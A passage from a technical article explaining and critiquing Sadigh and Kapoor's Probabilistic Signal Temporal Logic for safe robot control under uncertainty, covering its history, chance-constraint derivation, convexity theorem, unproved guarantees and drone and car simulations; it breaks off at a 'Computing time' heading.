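# Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic: Sadigh and Kapoor's method for safe control under uncertainty

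## The problem of safe control with a learned picture of the world

Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL) is a formal language for writing safety rules for robots that have only uncertain knowledge of their surroundings. Dorsa Sadigh, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft Research devised it, along with a method for computing control commands that keep a robot within such rules. Their main example is a small drone that has to take off, fly a short distance and land without hitting a ceiling whose exact position is not given in advance. Sensors label points in the air around the drone as free or blocked, and a classifier, a statistical model that sorts points into these two classes, uses the labels to estimate where the free space ends. Early in the flight, the drone has to move while there are few labels and the estimate is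 poor.

In *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Sadigh and Kapoor (2016) argued that a controller has to take account of how reliable its predictions are, because it is almost impossible to guarantee a prediction system that works at all times. They put a probability inside the rule instead of treating the classifier's best estimate of the ceiling as exact: at each moment, the drone must be in free space with a probability above 95 per cent. The classifier supplies that probability, and an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan satisfying a list of constraints, computes the flight path. New sensor readings change the classifier's estimate and therefore the constraint, and the optimiser plans again.

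The system therefore learns the constraint but not the controller. An engineer supplies the drone's equations of motion, the form of the rule and the objective to minimise, and the optimiser computes new commands at every step. In reinforcement learning, the control policy itself is trained, so any guarantee requires a proof about how the trained policy behaves. Training only the picture of the world leaves less to verify, but the method then depends heavily on the classifier being about as uncertain as it should be.

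### History

In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh thanks Kapoor, Jeannette Wing and Eric Horvitz for conversations in Redmond, Washington, in the summer of 2014 that shaped her research, and she describes PrSTL as joint work with Kapoor at Microsoft Research. Sadigh and Kapoor first posted the work as a preprint, *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, in October 2015. In the same month, Chanyeol Yoo and Calin Belta posted a preprint on a logic with the same name, which Sadigh and Kapoor describe as later than theirs, so "probabilistic signal temporal logic" does not always refer to the same definition in later literature.

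The finished paper came out in June 2016 at Robotics: Science and Systems in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A month later Microsoft created a project page, Microsoft Research's *Safe Autonomous Flight Everywhere* (2016), with the paper as its only related publication. The project aimed to build a system that could give safety guarantees in an uncertain world, whatever the type of vehicle. Wing, then a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, placed the paper within a wider programme on the safety of computer-controlled physical systems. In *Cyber-physical systems you can bet your life on*, Wing wrote that researchers were already trying to extend PrSTL into full probabilistic programs, whose variables take their values from probability distributions. Kapoor took this approach with Dey and Shah in *Probabilistic Safety Programs* (2016), which proposed programs that represent both the uncertainty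 about the environment and the safety conditions, and that estimate how likely a planned trajectory is to stay safe.

PrSTL became chapter 9 of Sadigh's thesis, in the part on safe control. The other part is about people, and its chapter 5 presents a way to learn what someone wants from a robot by showing them two possible trajectories, such as two driving manoeuvres, and asking which they prefer. An algorithm picks each pair so that the answer rules out as many candidate preferences as possible. Both parts address a concern Sadigh states in her introduction, that robots act on models learned from data and those models can be inaccurate.

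Sadigh's later group at Stanford is better known for its work on preferences. In 2019 it combined human demonstrations with preference questions to learn a robot's goals, according to Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Professor Dorsa Sadigh*. She did continue to work on uncertain perception and temporal logic for a while, and co-wrote a 2018 journal article on a closely related formalism, *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, with Jha, Raman and others. But several of the 2023 to 2026 titles in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications*, her group's own list, concern preferences, and none mentions temporal logic.

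### Rules about time

PrSTL extends Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. An STL rule starts from predicates, which are inequalities about measured quantities, each true or false at any one moment. If h is the drone's height in metres, then "h < 2" is a predicate. Ordinary connectives (and, or, not) join predicates together, and temporal operators say when they have to hold. Let d be the distance in metres to the landing pad:

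- *Always*, written G: the rule G[0,5] (h < 2) holds if the drone stays below 2 metres for the whole of the next 5 seconds.
- *Eventually*, written F: the rule F[0,10] (d < 0.1) holds if the drone comes within 10 centimetres of the pad at some moment in the next 10 seconds.
- *Until*, written U: the rule (h < 2) U[0,10] (d < 0.1) holds if the drone gets that close to the pad within 10 seconds and stays below 2 metres up to then.

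Operators can also be nested. The rule G[0,10] F[1,6] (d < 0.1) requires that, for every moment in the next 10 seconds, the drone is close to the pad at some point between 1 and 6 seconds later. Checking whether a flight satisfies this rule may require observing it for 16 seconds, the sum of the two upper limits.

An STL formula can also yield a number as well as a yes or no. This number, called robustness, shows by how much a flight kept or broke the rule. For "always below 2 metres", it is the smallest value of 2 − h over the interval, so a flight that peaks at 1.7 metres scores 0.3 and one that peaks at 2.1 metres scores −0.1.

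### Planning a few steps at a time

Sadigh and Kapoor use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, to choose commands that satisfy a rule. The controller has a model, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), of how the state x (position, speed, tilt and so on) changes under a command u. It searches for the sequence of H commands that gives the lowest total cost while the predicted trajectory satisfies the rule. It then carries out only the first command, measures the new state, and solves the problem again. With steps of a tenth of a second and H = 20, a drone would plan two seconds ahead and replan every tenth of a second.

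The short horizon keeps the computation manageable and, as Sadigh points out, suits sensors with a limited range. It also suits a controller whose information keeps improving, because a bad estimate of the ceiling affects only the steps the drone takes before the next correction. But a two-second plan can lead into a dead end three seconds away, and a rule like the 16-second one above extends past the horizon, so the controller has to assume something about the time beyond it. Sadigh and Kapoor acknowledge in the preprint that the approach does not guarantee a globally optimal result, and defend it on the grounds that it has worked well in practice.

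### Constraints that hold with a stated probability

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε rather than with certainty, where ε is the permitted probability of violation. Sadigh and Kapoor cite several sources for the underlying mathematics, including a 1963 article by Cornelis van de Panne and W. Popp on finding the cheapest cattle feed that supplies enough protein with a given probability.

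Suppose the software's estimate of the ceiling height is a normal distribution with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A requirement that the drone be below the ceiling with probability 0.95 then becomes an ordinary height limit of 2 − 1.645 × 0.1, or about 1.84 metres, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent of a normal distribution in one tail. If more readings shrink the standard deviation to 2 centimetres, the limit rises to about 1.97 metres. If instead the standard deviation stays at 10 centimetres and the engineer lowers ε, the allowed probability of violating the requirement, from 0.05 to 0.001, the limit drops to about 1.69 metres. The spread of the estimate and the chosen ε determine the safety margin, so nobody has to set it by hand. The 0.95 in this example applies to one moment of the flight, which is a weaker guarantee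 than 0.95 for the whole flight.

### A distribution over boundaries

An ordinary classifier does not provide the spread in the right form. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. It assigns a point x to one class or the other according to the sign of the weighted sum w·x, where w is a vector of weights. Standard training returns a single w, and therefore a single boundary.

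A Bayesian linear classifier returns a probability distribution over w. It begins with a prior p(w), a spread of plausibility over all boundaries before any data, and then multiplies in the data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) × ∏ᵢ I[sgn(w·xᵢ) = tᵢ]

Here xᵢ is a labelled point, tᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and I[…] equals 1 if the boundary puts the point on the correct side and 0 if it does not. The result is the posterior. In one dimension, for example, if the sensors have found free air at 1.5 metres and an obstacle at 2.5 metres, every ceiling height in between fits the data, and the posterior covers all of them. A new reading of free air at 1.9 metres rules out every height below 1.9 metres.

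In this form the posterior has sharp edges and is awkward to compute with, so Sadigh and Kapoor use Expectation Propagation, a standard technique, to approximate it by a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean w̄ and covariance Σ. Under this approximation, the value w·x at any point x is also Gaussian, with mean w̄·x and variance xᵀΣx, so a chance constraint on it becomes an explicit inequality, much as it did for the ceiling height above.

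The Gaussian gives some weight to boundaries that the data have ruled out. The product formula assumes that every label is correct, so one wrong label is enough to give the true boundary a probability of zero. The 95 per cent in a PrSTL rule is therefore a probability according to this model. How often the drone would actually hit the ceiling depends on how well the model fits the sensors and the ceiling.

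### The alternatives in 2016

Engineers already had several ways to get guarantees about a moving machine, and Sadigh and Kapoor have an objection to each.

Reachability analysis computes the set of states from which a system can reach a danger, or can be sure to avoid it. Its guarantees are strong because they can cover everything that an opponent or a disturbance might do within the model. By 2014 researchers had also combined it with learning, so that a system could improve its behaviour online while the computed set kept it away from danger. But the method requires a lot of computation. In their survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) likewise say that robust guarantees require solving a high-dimensional partial differential equation, at least approximately. A drone model with position, velocity, orientation and rotation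 rates has twelve dimensions, and a grid with only ten points along each would have a trillion points.

Synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from computer science. LTL has operators like those of STL but no clock or real-valued quantities. Its basic statements are propositions such as "the robot is in the kitchen". An algorithm divides the robot's world into cells, translates the rule into an automaton (a machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it), and searches the combination of the two for a strategy. If the environment can interfere, the search becomes a game, and a winning strategy satisfies the rule whatever the environment does. LTL is also good for endless tasks, such as returning to the charger forever. Another strength, as Tumova and colleagues note, is that synthesis problems are generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL.

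Sadigh and Kapoor object that synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) requires dividing up both time and space, and the number of cells explodes as dimensions are added. They grant that LTL works for high-level planning but consider it unsuitable for low-level control. Their objection about time is weaker, since their own controller also works in discrete time steps. But their method does avoid dividing up space, so positions and speeds remain real numbers.

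Robust control treats uncertainty as a disturbance in the equations of motion and looks for the best strategy against the worst disturbance within some bound. If the bound is right, the guarantee holds without any assumption about probabilities, but the controller has to be cautious. If an engineer will say only that the ceiling is between 1.7 and 2.3 metres, a robust controller keeps the drone under 1.7 metres, however improbable the low values are. A Gaussian estimate fits this scheme badly because it has no lowest value, so someone would have to choose a cut-off. In the preprint, Sadigh and Kapoor called worst-case design "inapplicable and too conservative". In the conference paper they wrote only that it "can be a conservative assumption", which seems fairer. Robust control also deals directly with disturbances to the motion, such as a gust of wind. Sadigh and Kapoor's equations of motion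 contain no random disturbance, so a gust would have to enter through the safety rule.

The closest earlier approach used deterministic STL. In 2014 Vasumathi Raman and colleagues showed how to translate STL rules into constraints for a receding-horizon controller. The method can express deadlines and distances directly, without dividing space into cells. It produces a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the condition in an "eventually" rule is met at a given moment. Such programs are hard to solve in the worst case, and longer rules and finer time steps add more choices, but good solvers often handle them in reasonable time. Sadigh worked with Raman on a 2015 extension for surroundings that may act as an adversary.

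The weakness of STL is that someone has to specify exact numbers. "Stay below 2 metres" assumes that the ceiling is known to be at 2 metres, and Sadigh and Kapoor regard such exact knowledge as unrealistic for most robots. Other groups had already used chance constraints in controllers for city driving, and there was work on temporal logic for systems with random transitions. But Sadigh and Kapoor could not find earlier work in which the rule itself included the uncertainty of a sensor or a classifier. To write such rules, they kept STL's temporal operators and the receding horizon, and changed the predicates.

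## The logic, the controller and what was proved

A PrSTL predicate puts a probability around an inequality. Sadigh and Kapoor write the inequality as λ < 0, where λ is a function of the robot's state and commands. Inside λ is a random quantity α, which stands for whatever the robot is unsure of, such as the weights of the classifier's boundary. If ξ is a trajectory and ξ(t) is its state and command at time t, the predicate holds at time t when

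P(λ(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε

The trajectory is not random. For a given position, P is the share of the posterior over α for which that position counts as safe. If a wall stands at an uncertain distance W along a corridor, λ is the vehicle's position minus W, and P is the probability that the vehicle is still short of the wall. Each predicate can have its own ε, so an engineer can require more certainty of avoiding people than of avoiding shrubs. The inequality is strict, so no trajectory can satisfy a predicate whose ε is zero. If α has only one possible value, P is either 0 or 1 and the predicate becomes an ordinary STL predicate. In Yoo and Belta's logic of the same name, from *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015), λ is instead the probability threshold, a number between 0 and 1.

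### Combining predicates

Comparing P with 1 − ε makes each predicate either true or false. The operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" then work on those values as they do in STL. "A until B" requires A to hold up to and including the moment when B holds.

None of the operators combines probabilities, and this matters most for "or". Suppose a person is standing in either the left or the right half of a corridor, with probability 0.5 each. One half is certainly free, but the rule "the left is free or the right is free" fails at ε = 0.05 because neither statement reaches 0.95 alone. This is the right result for a robot that has to commit to one side. "And" is more lenient than it looks, because two statements can each have a probability just above 0.95 but a joint probability of only about 0.90. For "always" over many steps, the joint probability can be far lower.

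### A negation that is not the opposite

Sadigh and Kapoor define the negation of a predicate by reversing the sign of λ:

P(−λ(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε

In the corridor, the negation of "the vehicle is short of the wall" is therefore "the vehicle is past the wall", held to the same confidence threshold. If the vehicle is at the wall's most likely position, each statement has a probability of 0.5. At ε = 0.05 each needs a probability above 0.95, so both fail, whereas in ordinary logic exactly one of them must hold.

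A predicate and its negation cannot both be true if ε is at most 0.5, because each would need a probability above one half and the two events are mutually exclusive. In the 2015 preprint, Sadigh and Kapoor allowed any ε up to 1. With ε = 0.6, each statement needs only a probability above 0.4, so both are true at even odds. Sadigh and Kapoor acknowledge in the preprint that this can happen, and the conference paper rules it out by capping ε at 0.5.

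The difference can confuse readers of later work. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), Li, Nuzzo and colleagues describe PrSTL as a logic in which a predicate and its negation can both be true. This description fits the preprint but not the conference version. Their own logic, Stochastic Signal Temporal Logic, keeps ordinary negation, so the negation of "the probability is at least 0.95" is "the probability is below 0.95".

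PrSTL's unusual negation has an advantage for safety rules. The rule "if someone is on the crossing, drive slowly" translates into logic as "no one is on the crossing, or the car drives slowly". With PrSTL's negation, the car may go fast only if the crossing is empty with a probability above 0.95. Ordinary negation would let it go fast whenever the probability that someone is there is below 0.95, even if that probability is 0.5. An engineer can write the cautious rule in either logic, but in PrSTL the obvious translation is already the cautious one.

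### From a probability to an inequality

For a general distribution, computing P means integrating over every possible α, which is too slow to do inside an optimiser. Sadigh and Kapoor therefore give their full solution for the case where λ is a weighted sum of the entries of the state, λ = αᵀx, and the weights α have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. As with the classifier's w·x, the sum αᵀx is then Gaussian, with mean μᵀx and standard deviation s = √(xᵀΣx), which is the same as the length ‖Σ^½x‖. Let ν be a standard normal variable and Φ its cumulative distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability that ν is below z. The derivation goes as follows:

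1. The requirement is P(αᵀx < 0) > 1 − ε.
2. Writing αᵀx as μᵀx + sν turns it into P(ν < −μᵀx/s) > 1 − ε.
3. By the definition of Φ, this is Φ(−μᵀx/s) > 1 − ε.
4. The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), and the requirement becomes Φ(μᵀx/s) < ε.
5. Φ is an increasing function, so applying its inverse to both sides gives μᵀx/s < Φ⁻¹(ε).
6. Multiplying by s and rearranging gives μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε)‖Σ^½x‖ < 0.

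The derivation printed in both the preprint and the conference paper mistakenly divides by the variance xᵀΣx instead of the standard deviation, but its last line is correct. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give an almost identical derivation with the square root included.

To apply the formula to the wall, the state needs an extra entry that always equals 1, because a weighted sum without a constant term can describe only boundaries that pass through the origin. Let x be (position, 1) and α be (1, −W), where W has a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Then μᵀx is the position minus 2, and ‖Σ^½x‖ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, the constraint is

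position − 2 + 1.645 × 0.1 < 0

and the vehicle must stay below about 1.84 metres, the same limit as for the ceiling in the earlier example. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the limit drops to about 1.51 metres.

The formula also shows why ε is capped at 0.5. At that value, Φ⁻¹(ε) is zero, so the margin vanishes and the vehicle can drive up to the best estimate of 2 metres. Above 0.5, the margin changes sign, and greater uncertainty lets the vehicle drive further. At ε = 0.6, for example, the limit is about 2.03 metres with the smaller standard deviation and 2.08 metres with the larger one. The cap also keeps the constraint convex. When ε is at most 0.5, the formula adds a non-negative multiple of a length to a linear term, which gives a second-order cone constraint, a convex type that solvers handle well. When ε is larger, the formula subtracts a multiple of the length, and the constraint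 is no longer convex.

In the wall example, the margin is the same everywhere because only the wall's distance is uncertain. If a ceiling's height and slope are both uncertain, the margin grows with distance. Suppose the two are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 metres for the height directly overhead and 0.05 metres per metre for the slope. Four metres away, the ceiling's height has a standard deviation of about 0.22 metres, and the 95 per cent margin is 0.37 metres, compared with 0.16 metres directly overhead.

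Sadigh and Kapoor argue that the Gaussian form is not too restrictive, since it covers Bayesian linear classifiers and standard techniques can approximate other distributions by a Gaussian. This is a reasonable way to get a computable controller, but the quality of the approximation matters more as ε gets smaller. According to the Stanford slides, a confidence level of 0.999 is "meaningless" to anyone unsure about the tails of the distribution. Using several Gaussians is one way to depend less on a single one. In *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), Yan, Kashima and colleagues consider drones whose position readings an attacker may have shifted. They compute the probability of intrusion into a no-fly zone for each plausible shift and pass the highest probability to a PrSTL monitor.

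### Encoding the operators

The derivation handles one predicate at one moment. To handle whole formulas, Sadigh and Kapoor give every formula two binary variables, p and q, at each time step. Setting p to 1 forces the formula to hold and setting q to 1 forces its negation to hold, while setting either to 0 imposes no constraint.

The deterministic method in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) needs only one variable for a formula and its negation. The variable z equals 1 exactly when the formula holds, so 1 − z represents the negation. One variable is not enough in PrSTL, because a formula and its negation may both fail to hold.

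A few inequalities connect the variables of a formula to those of its parts:

- For "not A": p(not A) ≤ q(A) and q(not A) ≤ p(A).
- For "A and B": p(A and B) ≤ p(A), p(A and B) ≤ p(B), and q(A and B) ≤ q(A) + q(B).
- For "always A": the same inequalities as for "and", applied to A at each time step in the interval.

The other operators follow from these. "A or B" is shorthand for "not (not A and not B)", and "eventually A" for "not (always not A)".

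Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle. Let A mean "the car is left of the obstacle", B mean "the car is right of the obstacle", and N mean "not A and not B", so that the rule "A or B" is "not N". The controller sets p(not N) = 1. The first inequality for "not" gives p(not N) ≤ q(N), so q(N) must be 1. The last inequality for "and" gives q(N) ≤ q(not A) + q(not B), so at least one of the terms on the right must be 1. If q(not A) is 1, the second inequality for "not", q(not A) ≤ p(A), makes p(A) equal to 1, and the Gaussian constraint for passing on the left applies. The optimiser can then leave p(B) at 0, so the constraint for passing on the right has no effect. A common way to switch a constraint off, which Raman and colleagues use for linear predicates, is to add M(1 − p) to its right-hand side. M is a very large number, so any plan satisfies the constraint when p is 0.

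The optimiser chooses the side along with the commands, and its choice can change at every time step. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

### The convexity theorem

Sadigh and Kapoor call formulas that use only predicates, "and" and "always" Convex PrSTL. Because these formulas have no "or", "eventually" or "until", the controller doesn't have to choose between different ways of satisfying them. The only theorem in their paper is that finding the best commands for such a formula is a convex problem if the cost is convex.

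The proof uses the Gaussian derivation, which shows that each predicate restricts the plan to a convex set. "And" requires the plan to be in two such sets at once, and the intersection of convex sets is convex. In discrete time, "always" is a finite series of "ands", so it also preserves convexity. Every p has to be 1, so the 0/1 variables can be dropped.

PrSTL's negation also helps here, because reversing the sign of λ produces another constraint of the same convex form. Ordinary negation would require the plan to lie outside a cone, a region that is not convex. Li and colleagues encounter such a constraint in their first worked example and then develop linear approximations with 0/1 variables.

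The theorem as printed omits a condition that its proof needs, which is that the predicted states depend linearly on the commands. It covers the paper's general model of motion, which may be nonlinear and may include on/off states. A robot that moves one metre in a commanded direction and must not climb more than half a metre shows why the condition matters. The robot may move horizontally to the right (0 degrees) or to the left (180 degrees), but the average of those directions is straight up, which is not allowed. The set of permitted directions is therefore not convex, even though the rule is linear in height. Raman and colleagues state the matching theorem for STL more carefully, saying that a problem that is convex without the logic remains convex when the logic is added. Sadigh and Kapoor's algorithm meets the linearity condition, at least for continuous states, by replacing the equations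 of motion with a linear approximation at every step.

The theorem makes control under Convex PrSTL much faster to compute. For general PrSTL formulas, the controller has to solve a mixed-integer semidefinite program, which combines 0/1 choices with convex constraints on matrices. Such problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them in time that grows polynomially with their size. The size grows linearly with the number of predicates and operators in the formula. For Convex PrSTL, the time grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so twice as many constraints take about eight times as long. Mixed formulas fall in between, since the controller needs 0/1 variables only for the non-convex parts.

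### The control loop

The controller first runs without feedback for a short time to build up a history. It then repeats these steps:

1. It linearises the equations of motion around the current state.
2. It takes new sensor readings and updates the posterior over α.
3. It rebuilds the rule with the new μ and Σ and translates it into constraints.
4. It adds the linearised motion and the recent history as further constraints.
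5. It searches for the sequence of H commands with the lowest cost.
6. It carries out the first command, adds the result to the history and starts again.

The controller uses the history because some rules depend on what has already happened. If a drone must pass a charging pad at least once every few seconds, the controller needs a record of when it last did so. In the preprint, the controller kept the entire past, so the problem grew as the flight went on. The conference version keeps only the most recent stretch, equal in length to the horizon, so the size of the problem stays fixed.

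The controller builds the constraints for all H planned steps from data the robot already has. It therefore does not favor a plan for leading to a better view of the ceiling, even if a small detour would reduce the uncertainty and allow a faster route. In *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021), the predicates instead describe the robot's belief at each step, and a rule applies to a whole trajectory of beliefs. This version still caps ε at 0.5.

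### What was not proved

If the optimiser finds a plan, the Gaussian derivation ensures that each planned step meets its required probability under the posterior and the linearised model. Sadigh and Kapoor do not prove that a robot that keeps replanning will continue to meet these probabilities.

There may be no valid plan at the next step. Suppose the vehicle is at 1.80 metres, within its limit of 1.84, when a new reading moves the estimate of the wall from 2 metres to 1.9, with the same standard deviation of 0.1. The new limit is about 1.74 metres. The vehicle is already past it, and no command can change its current position. The algorithm has no step for this case. An engineer could raise ε temporarily, but it would have to rise to about 0.16, more than three times the risk that the rule was meant to allow.

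Controllers that use STL rather than PrSTL can have the same problem. Raman and colleagues prove that their controller obeys a rule indefinitely, but only if it finds a solution at every step, and they list feasibility among the questions that arise for this kind of control. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, note that STL constraints can leave the optimiser without a solution. The existing remedies they describe keep the robot moving by weakening the rule, which can mean loosening the required distances, shifting the time limits or giving up part of the rule. Wu and Lyu loosen the distances, but only up to a limit, so that a required gap of 2 may shrink to 1 but no further.

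Linearisation leaves another gap, because the optimiser plans with a linear approximation of the drone's motion while the drone follows the full equations. In a model linearised with the drone level, tilting does not reduce the vertical lift, but at a tilt of 30 degrees the real vertical lift is 13 per cent lower. Replanning limits how long the error builds up, and for gentle flight it may well be negligible. But Sadigh and Kapoor give no bound on the error and add no margin for it, so the 95 per cent probability applies to the predicted position and not necessarily to the real one.

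The most serious gap, in my judgement of the three, concerns time beyond the horizon.

Sadigh and Kapoor describe their encoding as optimistic, meaning that the controller treats an "always" rule as satisfied beyond the last planned step. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, so it cannot stop before a wall 45 metres ahead. With a two-second horizon, however, a plan to continue at the same speed covers only 40 metres and breaks no constraint. The optimiser will run out of feasible plans only after the car has moved closer to the wall.

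"Eventually" rules have the opposite weakness. While the deadline lies beyond the planning horizon, the encoding leaves out the inequality that would make the robot act. A drone that has ten seconds to reach a pad but plans only two seconds ahead can therefore delay heading there. By the time the deadline comes within the horizon, the pad may be too far away to reach in time.

Raman and colleagues avoid this optimism by making the horizon at least as long as the time span of the rule, and twice as long for rules that must hold forever. This makes each problem larger. Another common remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as a standstill. With a two-second horizon, that would limit the car in the example to 8 metres per second.

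## What the simulations showed

The evidence for the controller comes largely from three simulations, two with a drone and one with a car, because nobody has proved that the robot stays safe as it keeps replanning. Sadigh and Kapoor ran the simulations in a Matlab toolbox that they released with the paper. The toolbox turns PrSTL rules into constraints and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

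### A drone under an uncertain ceiling

The first example uses a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has twelve dimensions. The controller sets the thrust and three commands that turn the drone about its axes. The drone takes off from (0, 0, 0) and has to land at (1, 1, 0), about 1.4 metres away. At each planned step, the cost is the squared distance to the goal plus a penalty for tilting, which keeps the flight smooth. Non-probabilistic constraints limit the roll, pitch and thrust commands to a magnitude of 0.3.

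The ceiling hangs over the route, and the sensors label a grid of points around the drone's body. The rule to stay in free space has ε = 0.05 and takes effect 0.1 seconds into the flight, so that the drone has some data first. The controller uses steps of 0.03 seconds and H = 20, so each plan covers 0.6 seconds.

The printed formula for this rule leaves out the constant term so, taken literally, it covers only boundaries that pass through the drone's take-off point. This is probably a notation error, since Sadigh and Kapoor include the constant in a later paper on a ground robot.

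The first plan satisfied the 95 per cent constraint according to the classifier, but it went through the real ceiling. In the preprint, Sadigh and Kapoor explain that the initial estimate placed the ceiling too high, and that the drone would have crashed if it had kept using that estimate. New labels then moved the estimated boundary, the optimiser replanned under the corrected constraint, and the drone reached its goal without a collision. The published snapshots show the flight at 0.18, 0.63 and 1.02 seconds, or after 6, 21 and 34 steps.

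If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, any single planned point would lie beyond the ceiling at most one time in twenty. A plan with 20 points is more likely to include at least one such point, so a bad first plan could have been bad luck. One flight can't settle this, but overconfidence seems the more likely explanation. At take-off the classifier has labels only from the drone's immediate surroundings. If all of those points are free, they show that the ceiling is further away but not how much further, so the classifier's estimate of the distance depends mainly on the prior that the engineer chose.

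The 95 per cent rule therefore didn't prevent the collision by itself. The drone also had to sense the ceiling while it could still turn away, and PrSTL doesn't check for this. A drone that flies at 2 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.4 metres to stop. If its sensors reach only 0.3 metres, it can satisfy the rule at every step until it is too late to avoid the ceiling.

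### A drone unsure of its battery

In the second example, the goal is in the air at (1, 1, −0.9). Negative z means above the ground, so the drone has to climb to 0.9 metres. The battery level becomes a thirteenth dimension of the state. If the drone is going to be above 0.1 metres at any moment in the next 0.3 seconds, the probability that its battery is above a minimum level must be at least 80 per cent (ε = 0.2). Radio communication and other factors make the level uncertain, and the model represents them as Gaussian noise whose variance, tσ², grows with time t.

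With σ = 0 the battery level is certain, and the drone flies up to the goal. With σ = 10 it stays below 0.1 metres whenever confidence in the battery is too low. If that confidence never rises enough, the drone never reaches the goal, which is appropriate for a safety rule.

The two versions of the paper model the battery differently. In the preprint, the battery starts at 10 and drains at a rate equal to the size of the thrust command. The conference version applies that rate to the logarithm of the battery level, so thrust uses a proportion of the remaining charge. After one second at the maximum command of 0.3, the battery falls from 10 to 9.7 in the preprint but loses 26 per cent of its charge in the conference version.

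Both versions use σ = 10, but its meaning differs. In the preprint, the standard deviation at t = 1 is as large as the full initial charge. In the conference version, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the charge by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In both, the example compares perfect knowledge of the battery with almost none. It confirms that the rule responds to uncertainty in the right direction, but testing a few values in between would have shown how much uncertainty keeps the drone down.

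### A right turn at a red light

In the third example, the task is for an autonomous car to turn right at a red light while another car approaches. Each car's state is its position, heading and speed. The preprint lists rules that make the cars obey the traffic light and stay on the road. The autonomous car's controller is given the other car's position and heading but only an estimate of its speed, a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The controller plans two seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

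To avoid a crash, the car must at every step be at least 0.4 units ahead of or behind the other car along the x-axis, or at least 0.4 units to either side of it along the y-axis. Each of these four conditions has ε = 0.2, so at least one of them must have a probability of at least 80 per cent.

With σ = 0, the autonomous car turns before the other car has passed. With σ = 0.4, it waits and turns afterwards. Suppose the other car is driving along the x-axis. An error in its speed then affects only its x-position, and the error grows with time. The standard deviation of the position is 0.4 after one second and 0.8 after two. For 80 per cent confidence, the Gaussian constraint multiplies these values by 0.84, which gives the following gaps in the paper's distance units:

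| Time ahead | Gap with σ = 0 | Added margin with σ = 0.4 | Total gap with σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 2 seconds | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.07 |

To turn first, the car has to stay ahead of the other car's predicted position by a gap that more than doubles over the planning horizon. Waiting avoids this because the controller measures the other car's position again at every step, which keeps the margin for the next moment small. After the other car has passed, the controller no longer has to predict its position.

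The rule is also cautious because it requires 80 per cent confidence in one particular condition. Suppose a plan would put the autonomous car 1.0 units in front of the other car's predicted position, in the same lane, in two seconds' time. The probability that it will be at least 0.4 units ahead is about 77 per cent. There is another 4 per cent chance that the other car will be much faster than expected and go past, leaving the autonomous car at least 0.4 units behind. The probability that the cars will be far enough apart is therefore 81 per cent, but the rule rejects the plan because neither condition reaches 80 per cent alone. If the rule used the combined probability, a gap of about 0.95 would be enough instead of 1.07.

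This caution is small compared with the leniency of ε = 0.2, which allows up to a 20% chance at each step that the chosen condition fails. Few passengers would accept that risk for a right turn. With ε = 0.001, the required gap after two seconds would be about 2.87 units, and a car in steady traffic might wait a long time to turn.

Sadigh and Kapoor describe the second trajectory, in which the car waits, as safer. That is plausible, but they report no collision in either run and don't measure how much risk the waiting removes.

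### Three examples as evidence

The examples show that the method runs on a nonlinear drone model with twelve dimensions, and that more uncertainty makes the robots more careful. But they are weak evidence that the method keeps robots safe, because Sadigh and Kapoor present only individual trajectories. They don't report how often the controller breaks its rules over repeated trials, compare it with a rival controller, or test it on a real drone.

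Repeated trials would have been the easiest of these to add. At the paper's stated limit of 2 seconds per step, the 34 steps up to the last snapshot take at most 68 seconds to compute, so a hundred such flights under randomly placed ceilings would have taken less than two hours. Even 59 flights without a collision would have been enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the collision rate was below 5 per cent per flight. Later work on checking guarantees against data uses much larger samples. For example, *pacSTL* (2025) uses 1,500 test trajectories for a simulated quadrotor with a height limit.

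The ceiling example doesn't compare the method with a controller that ignores uncertainty, so it doesn't show what the probabilities contribute. A drone that replanned just as often but trusted its best estimate of the ceiling might also have arrived safely. MIT researchers did compare the two approaches for NanoMap, a different system that helps drones navigate with uncertain positions. According to Robohub's *programming drones to fly in the face of uncertainty*, a drone that had drifted 5 per cent from its expected position crashed more than once every four flights if NanoMap ignored the uncertainty, but the crash rate was 2 per cent when NanoMap modelled it.

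### Computing time

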